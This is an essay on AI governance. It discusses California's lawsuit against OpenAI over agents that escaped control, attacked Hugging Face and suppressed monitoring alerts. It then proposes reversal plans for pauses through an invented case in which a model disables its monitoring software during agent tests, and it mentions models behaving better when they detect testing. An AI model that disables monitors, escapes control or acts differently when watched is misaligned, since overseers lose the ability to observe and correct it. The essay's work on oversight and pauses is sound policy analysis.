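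California wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices, end the alleged danger and give up profits from the conduct. It is also seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted each incident as one violation, the penalties would total little more than $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting every user OpenAI allegedly misled could produce a much larger figure, but the order to change its practices probably matters most. The two sides could also settle through a consent decree.

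OpenAI says the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI's objection to unequal treatment has some merit, because models from Anthropic and Meta also got into other organisations' systems. However, Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's incident was the most serious, and a state does not have to sue every company at once.

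California also uses OpenAI's disclosures against it. According to Boone, the complaint cites OpenAI's October report that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts. Companies may become less candid if every admission can end up in a lawsuit. But California argues that OpenAI already was not candid enough. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

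The lawsuit does not appear to rely on the 2025 memorandum. The opening pages of the California Attorney General's complaint do not mention it. The state filed in the court that the memorandum names for disputes, but it could have sued there without the memorandum.

The state's general laws also suit the case better than the memorandum does. Most of the memorandum's safety terms give the nonprofit's committee powers without specifying when it must use them. To prove a breach, California might have to show what the directors knew and whether they were thinking about profit, whereas under the general laws it can concentrate on what the company did and told the public. Those laws also carry penalties, which the memorandum lacks.

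### Which terms needed a new fight

OpenAI most clearly kept the terms that required a single public act or no action, as in the SEC's settlement with Musk and Tesla. It did not change its mission, stayed in California, kept Kolter off the company's board and apparently added another separate director. The committee's power to delay releases is a more impressive success because someone had to use it repeatedly against the company's immediate commercial interests.

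The promises about information worked less well. OpenAI had agreed to give Bonta's office "timely information about its operations" in connection with their regular meetings. The office had to use subpoenas to learn about the escaped agents, and it says even those produced little. The court has not ruled on that allegation, and the meetings may have been more useful than the public knows. But the memorandum does not specify which incidents OpenAI must report, or how quickly, so OpenAI could hold every scheduled meeting without mentioning an escape.

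California is now suing to change OpenAI's testing, in a case that could take years. In 2025 it might have obtained some of these changes, such as independent inspections of test environments, in exchange for not objecting to the restructuring. This was harder to see before the attack, because the negotiators were focused on the nonprofit's control and on released models. OpenAI's own specialists also failed to stop the agents in time.

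The attorneys general may get another chance to bargain before the lawsuit ends. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. OpenAI would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice if the public offering involved a change of control or weakened the nonprofit's special rights, though not for the offering alone. OpenAI would badly want to avoid a delay at that point.

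## Writing a reversal plan in advance

OpenAI's directors settled their terms for Altman's return in four days, under heavy pressure. An overseer can settle many of its terms before it acts by writing a reversal plan, which sets out what to ask for if it has to undo the action.

No overseer seems to have published a reversal plan for AI. The procedure here is inferred from earlier disputes, mainly those at OpenAI and Boeing and in Minneapolis, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

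### Published proposals for pauses

Researchers have written more about how to start a pause, and how to end one safely, than about how to abandon one. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes a five-step scheme. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities, pause work on any model that fails, and alert other developers, who pause similar work. They then investigate, and resume only when the model reaches certain safety thresholds. The paper also repeats earlier advice that developers should plan other uses for idle computing power and avoid promising release dates, which would reduce the losses from a pause and make it easier to sustain. But none of the five steps covers a developer that has to resume before its model reaches the thresholds.

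Companies' own policies have a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that Meta clearly commits to stop developing a model that reaches its critical threshold and has a detailed process for pausing. It also found that Meta did not address how it would withdraw a model already in use, probably because Meta releases models openly.

Proposals for international limits cover how the limits would end in more detail. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found that they mostly regulate how a state can leave early, and that none set particular criteria for ending the treaty altogether. For an AI treaty that capped the computing power used in training, Finke recommends a five-year term, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. A state could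 leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. The recommendation does not require the departing state to keep any safeguards.

Other proposals focus on the pause itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for stopping early because nobody can reliably predict when dangerous capabilities will appear. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes the technical controls, tracking systems and legal powers that could enforce a stop. A government could put all of these in place and still lose the political support to use them.

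Amodei has suggested that Congress could let a federal centre decide when a pause is warranted (CyberScoop, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, 2026). He also proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to develop the next one (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). These proposals would settle who starts a pause and how long a wait lasts, but not what concessions to ask for if a company or a new government cuts either short.

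Lifland comes closest to planning for failure. If China refuses the deal he wants governments to seek, he would have companies resume development as slowly as they can without losing to China, while looking for ways to slow China down. This fallback covers the speed of development, but a reversal plan also needs terms for the people who force the restart.

### The procedure

An overseer should begin by preserving the evidence and recording its reasons, including what it knows, what it doubts and what would change its mind. It should keep copies where the developer cannot delete them, since it may lose its access along with its authority. Keeping facts separate from legal advice helps, because the advice may lose its confidentiality if the overseer shares it. The overseer should also decide which facts it can publish without exposing an employee who helped it, a problem that OpenAI's directors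 reportedly faced with Murati.

The next step is to list who could force a reversal, how quickly, and what each of them needs. Employees can cripple a company in days, while a court may take weeks and a legislature months. The list helps the overseer avoid being surprised, or conceding to people who were never going to act. The rise in Anthropic's shares after its November announcement suggests that investors do not always oppose a pause. Staff may support one too. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of security concerns its own researchers had raised.

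The overseer then sets its minimum terms and some better ones. If it cannot get the minimum, it should refuse to sign anything, even if it has to lift the restriction. A worthless agreement can do more harm than none, because the developer can present it as the overseer's approval. Deciding the minimum in advance makes directors less likely to accept a bad offer when they are tired.

It should also draft the clauses in full, leaving blanks only for dates and names it cannot yet know. Vague wording is hard to notice when negotiations run late into the night, and the other side's lawyers may prefer it.

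The people who negotiate should not be able to sign an agreement, because otherwise the other side can put all its pressure on one or two individuals. Fixed instructions also help, as they do for the buyer's agent in Schelling's essay, because a negotiator who truthfully cannot drop the written report does not have to pretend to be stubborn.

Before acting, or on the same day, the overseer should brief a second overseer with its own legal powers, such as a state attorney general. This protects against the first overseer's removal or a change in its leadership. But the second overseer may start its own case, which the first cannot call off.

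The overseer needs two public statements, one for the action and one for a possible reversal. The first keeps opponents from supplying the only explanation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that in June 2026 the US government did not publish its order against Anthropic's models. The public therefore had to rely largely on the company's description. The second statement should make clear whether the danger has gone or the overseer has just given in. Without it, customers may assume that a model is safe because it is back on sale.

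Finally, the overseer sets dates for reviewing the restriction, to keep it from continuing out of habit or lapsing through inattention. Each review also needs a test, and Anthropic did not publish one for its January review. OpenAI was similarly vague in September, when, according to Beaumont, it promised to resume training only when it was "confident" in additional safeguards.

Reviews may have to become more frequent over time. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical model of mutual pauses, the time a lagging developer would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years of compliance. A review interval that is safe in the first year could therefore be too long in the third. Finke warns that opponents can time their lobbying around fixed review dates.

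### A five-day case

Hollis is an invented AI company with 900 employees and seven directors. Two weeks before the planned release of its Hollis 5 model, an outside testing firm gives the model 200 tasks to carry out as an agent. In six of them, the model switches off the software that monitors it. Engineers expect the repair to take eight weeks. Five directors want to pause the release. The other two directors and the chief executive, who is not on the board, oppose a pause.

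Before the board votes on the pause, it adopts this plan:

> The board is pausing Hollis 5 because the model disabled monitoring in 6 of 200 tasks, and nobody knows how often it would do so in customers' systems. The testing firm and the board's lawyers will each keep copies of the test logs and the correspondence about them. The pause will end when the model completes 1,000 new tasks for the testing firm without disabling monitoring. Staff could shut the company down within three days, the lead investor could withdraw on Friday, and large customers could leave with 30 days' notice. The minimum terms for an earlier release are a published outside investigation, a continued ban on agent use until the model passes the test, and automatic suspension after a breach. Better terms would add a $50 million bond and a new director with experience in AI safety. Two named directors may negotiate, but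 neither may sign an agreement, and any agreement needs five votes. The state attorney general will receive the board's reasons on the day of the pause, and any agreement 12 hours before the board signs it. The board has approved public statements for the pause and for an early release, and will review the pause every 14 days.

The test in the second clause is demanding, but passing it would not rule out failures. By a standard statistical rule, 1,000 tasks without a failure give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 0.3%. This holds only if the tasks resemble real use and the model does not behave better because it detects that it is being tested.

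The voting rule matters because two directors already want to release the model. With a simple majority of four, the chief executive would have to win over only two of the directors who voted for the pause, while a five-vote requirement would raise that to three.

The board announces the pause on Monday morning. It scores each of the chief executive's offers from 0, a full release without terms, to 100, a pause that lasts until the model passes the test.

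| Day | Pressure | Chief executive's offer | Score | Board's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 250 employees sign a letter demanding release | Full release on Thursday, then an internal review | 2 | Refuses, and publishes the test result |
| Tuesday | The largest customer, a bank, threatens to move to a rival | Full release, and an outside review delivered orally | 5 | Refuses, and asks the bank which features it needs |
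| Wednesday | 600 employees threaten to resign. The investor will withdraw $2 billion at 5 p.m. on Friday unless there is a release date | Full release, and a written report that stays private | 8 | Offers a release without agents, in return for the minimum terms, the bond and the new director |
| Thursday | Two of the five directors who backed the pause want to settle | Release without agents and a published report, but the chief executive decides whether there has been a breach | 28 | Offers to drop the bond and the new director if outsiders judge breaches and suspension is automatic |
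| Friday | The investor's deadline is five hours away | Accepts the board's Thursday offer | 35 | Signs |

The board makes progress on Wednesday because it has learned what each group needs. The bank mainly wants a better chatbot, and the investor wants a release date. The fault appears when the model works as an agent, so the board can meet both demands without allowing the most dangerous use.

The board did not offer this on Monday because it did not yet know whether a chatbot would be safe. Customers might have connected the model to their own software and turned it into an agent. By Wednesday, the testing firm had confirmed that the model cannot reach the monitoring software from the company's own chat app. If the board had known this at the start, it should have paused only agent use, rather than hold back a harmless product to bargain with.

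The final agreement reads:

> 1. **Release.** From Monday, Hollis may offer the model in its own chat app, with no access to outside software.
> 2. **Remaining limit.** Nobody inside or outside Hollis may run the model as an agent, except to test or repair it on isolated machines. The limit ends when the model completes 1,000 new tasks for the testing firm without disabling monitoring, or if the investigator finds that the original test was faulty.
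> 3. **Investigation.** The investigator named in this agreement will establish why Hollis's own tests missed the fault, who knew about it and when, whether anyone withheld information from the board, and whether the board acted reasonably. The investigator may see all records and interview all staff, and will deliver a written report within 60 days.
> 4. **Publication.** The investigator will send the full report to every director and the attorney general on the same day. Hollis will publish it within 14 days, removing only details that the investigator agrees would help an attacker. If Hollis does not publish it, the investigator may.
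> 5. **Restoration.** Hollis will stop accepting new users of the model the day after it misses the publication deadline, obstructs the investigation or breaks the remaining limit. If it does not end the breach within 14 days, it will withdraw the model. The testing firm decides whether Hollis has broken the limit, and the investigator decides whether it has missed the deadline or obstructed the investigation.
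> 6. **Changes.** Any change needs five directors' votes and ten days' notice to the attorney general. The board will keep seven seats until the report is public. The board will review the remaining limit after 90 days and publish its reasons for keeping or changing it.

The board attributes 20 of the final 35 points to the limit on agents, 8 to the published investigation and 7 to the restoration clause. The company and these figures are invented, but a real board could make similar estimates to compare offers quickly.

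Shareholders could replace the directors, and five new directors could vote to change the agreement's terms. Hollis therefore signs separate contracts with the investigator and the testing firm to give each its own rights. The attorney general is not a party to the agreement and could not sue to enforce it, but could act under consumer law if Hollis misled customers about the model's safety.

### Does planning for retreat invite it?

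A plan could make a reversal more likely. Opponents may push harder if they learn that the board has already drafted terms for backing down, and directors may back down sooner if they have a respectable way to do so.

The scale from the Hollis case gives a rough way to test this objection. A pause that holds is worth 100, a reversal without terms is worth 0, and a reversal with terms is worth 35. If there is a 40% chance of reversal, the expected values are:

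without a plan: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60

with a plan: 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 35 = 74

If the plan raises the chance of reversal from 40% to q, its value is 100 − 65q, which falls to 60 when q is about 0.62. The plan is still worth having unless it raises that chance above about 62%.

More generally, if p is the chance of reversal without a plan and t is the value of the terms, the plan is worthwhile as long as

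q < 100p / (100 − t)

| Value of the terms | Highest acceptable chance if it was 10% | If it was 40% | If it was 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 44% | 67% |
| 35 | 15% | 62% | 92% |
| 60 | 25% | 100% | Always worthwhile |

The objection is therefore most serious for an overseer in a strong position. If a regulator faces only a 10% chance of reversal, a plan that raises it by six percentage points does more harm than good, even if the terms are worth 35. The objection is also stronger if the developer is likely to break its promises. If the overseer expects to receive only 60% of the terms' value, they are worth 21 instead of 35, and the limit in the 40% case drops from 62% to about 51%.

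Even a short pause may have some value, since a few days can be enough to find a fault. If a reversal without terms is worth 20, having no plan is worth 68, and the plan is better only while the chance of reversal stays below about 49%. However, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) gives some support for valuing a short pause near zero. In its model, a pause is useful only if it lasts long enough to make later development safe and ends before rivals take the lead, and the best choice is either no pause or one that uses the developer's whole lead. In one example, making later development safe would take 35.5 months of research, but the developer's lead is only 12 months.

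Nobody has measured how much a plan changes the chance of reversal, and a plan could raise or lower it. A board that has prepared its public statement and knows what its customers need may hold out longer. OpenAI's board reversed itself within five days even though its terms had large gaps, so better preparation could hardly have made that reversal more likely. But that board had very little leverage, and a stronger overseer has more to lose from appearing ready to back down.

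### Secrecy and burned bridges

If opponents might exploit the plan, the overseer can try to keep it secret. Suppose the chance of reversal stays at 40% while the plan is secret but rises to 70% if opponents find out. A secret plan is then worth 74 to the board and an exposed one 54.5, compared with 60 for no plan. Writing the plan is worthwhile if the chance of a leak is below about 72%.

Hollis would have trouble keeping its plan secret, because the two directors who opposed the pause had read it. A public agency might have to release its plan under freedom of information law. It is more realistic to keep only the minimum terms and the estimates of pressure confidential, and to publish any rule that strengthens the overseer, such as one that no pause can end early without a public report.

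Publicity also lets an overseer stake its reputation on a demand. Schelling noted that negotiators can do this only if outsiders can see both the original demand and the final result. A developer might therefore offer better terms in exchange for keeping them confidential. If the overseer accepts, both it and the public lose this source of pressure.

Schelling's argument for self-binding is a deeper challenge to planning. He wrote that in bargaining "freedom may be freedom to capitulate", and that someone who burns their own bridges may defeat an opponent who still has a way back. By this logic, the Hollis board should have made retreat impossible, for example by encrypting the model and giving the testing firm the only key until the model passed.

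Burning its bridges would work very well for the board if the chief executive and staff gave way. If they did not, the company might collapse, and a rival might hire its engineers and release something worse. Suppose the board values that outcome at −100 and puts its chance at s. Burning its bridges is then worth 100 − 200s, which beats the plan's 74 only if s is below 13%, and beats having no plan only if s is below 20%.

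A stalemate can also arise by accident. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, with each letter binding its writer once signed. The two may sign incompatible promises before either receives the other's letter. The same problem could arise if a board made its pause irrevocable on the same morning that hundreds of employees publicly promised to resign.

Burning bridges therefore better suits a regulator whose opponent can give way without serious harm and learns of the commitment in time. A regulator that oversees several developers can also credibly say, as the Hollis board cannot, that the others would demand any concession it makes to one. A board with a weak fallback seems safer binding itself to its minimum terms than to the pause, because it can still lift the restriction, though not in return for an oral report.

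### Legal duties

Directors cannot simply promise to follow a plan whatever happens. In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), the Delaware Supreme Court refused to enforce a merger agreement that left the directors no effective way out if a better offer appeared. Although a safety agreement differs from a merger, a clause that forces directors to act against their duties could face a similar challenge. The plan should let the board depart from its terms when the law requires, provided the board first gets written legal advice, notifies the second overseer and publishes its reasons as far as the law allows.

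Legal duties can also support planning. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court allowed a shareholder to sue the directors of an ice cream company after a deadly listeria outbreak, because the complaint plausibly alleged that they had made no good-faith effort to monitor food safety. An AI company's directors could argue that deciding how to respond to a dangerous test result is part of their job. Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation have more discretion, since the law requires them to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's public purpose and the interests of people it affects.

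Securities law generally bars a publicly traded company from telling selected investors about a pause before it tells the market, and the company's statements must not mislead investors. A clause that made a restart depend on what rivals do could raise antitrust problems, which Alaga and Schuett identify as an obstacle to coordinated pauses. They suggest that having a third party, such as an auditor, notify other developers might avoid some of these problems.

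### Leverage used for other ends

An overseer could use a safety action to get something unrelated to safety. A regulator might seek a larger budget, a government might want political loyalty, and directors might put protection from lawsuits ahead of an investigation.

The June 2026 order against Anthropic shows how hard it can be to judge an overseer's motives. The Defense Department had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" in March, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). When the government lifted the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, as Bove (2026) reported. "Alignment" could refer to security, politics or both. The Amazon researchers had found a real way past the safeguards, which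 could explain the order without a hidden motive. But outsiders could not compare the order's stated reasons with the terms of its removal, because the government had not published the order.

If the overseer recorded the danger in a written plan before it began to bargain, later readers can check how each term reduces that danger. At Hollis, the ban on agent use clearly does, whereas appointing the new director would have done so only if that person knew enough to prevent a similar failure. An overseer with bad intentions could still write very broad reasons. The second overseer is a partial safeguard because it can object before the first one signs.

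### Mistaken actions

The six failures at Hollis might have come from a bug in the testing firm's software. In that case the company would have lost sales and submitted to an investigation over a fault that did not exist. An agreement can prolong such a mistake, especially if the overseer is embarrassed to admit it. The Hollis terms reduce this risk. They end the limit if the investigator finds that the test was faulty, and they have the investigator examine the board's decision as well as the company's conduct.

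A restriction may also be pointless because the danger exists elsewhere, as Anthropic argued about the June 2026 order. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* uses this example to argue that governments should control the most dangerous uses of AI rather than try to stop its development. An overseer can apply the same idea on a smaller scale by checking at each review whether rivals offer the same capability and whether its own restriction still makes anyone safer.

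As an end condition, Finke rates a fixed time limit as easy to verify but a poor guide to whether the danger has passed, and progress in safety as a better guide but harder to verify. Hollis uses a test to end the limit and a date to make the board reconsider it. If the limit had expired after 90 days, the company could have waited instead of making the repair. With no review date, a board that had lost interest could have left a mistaken limit in place for years.
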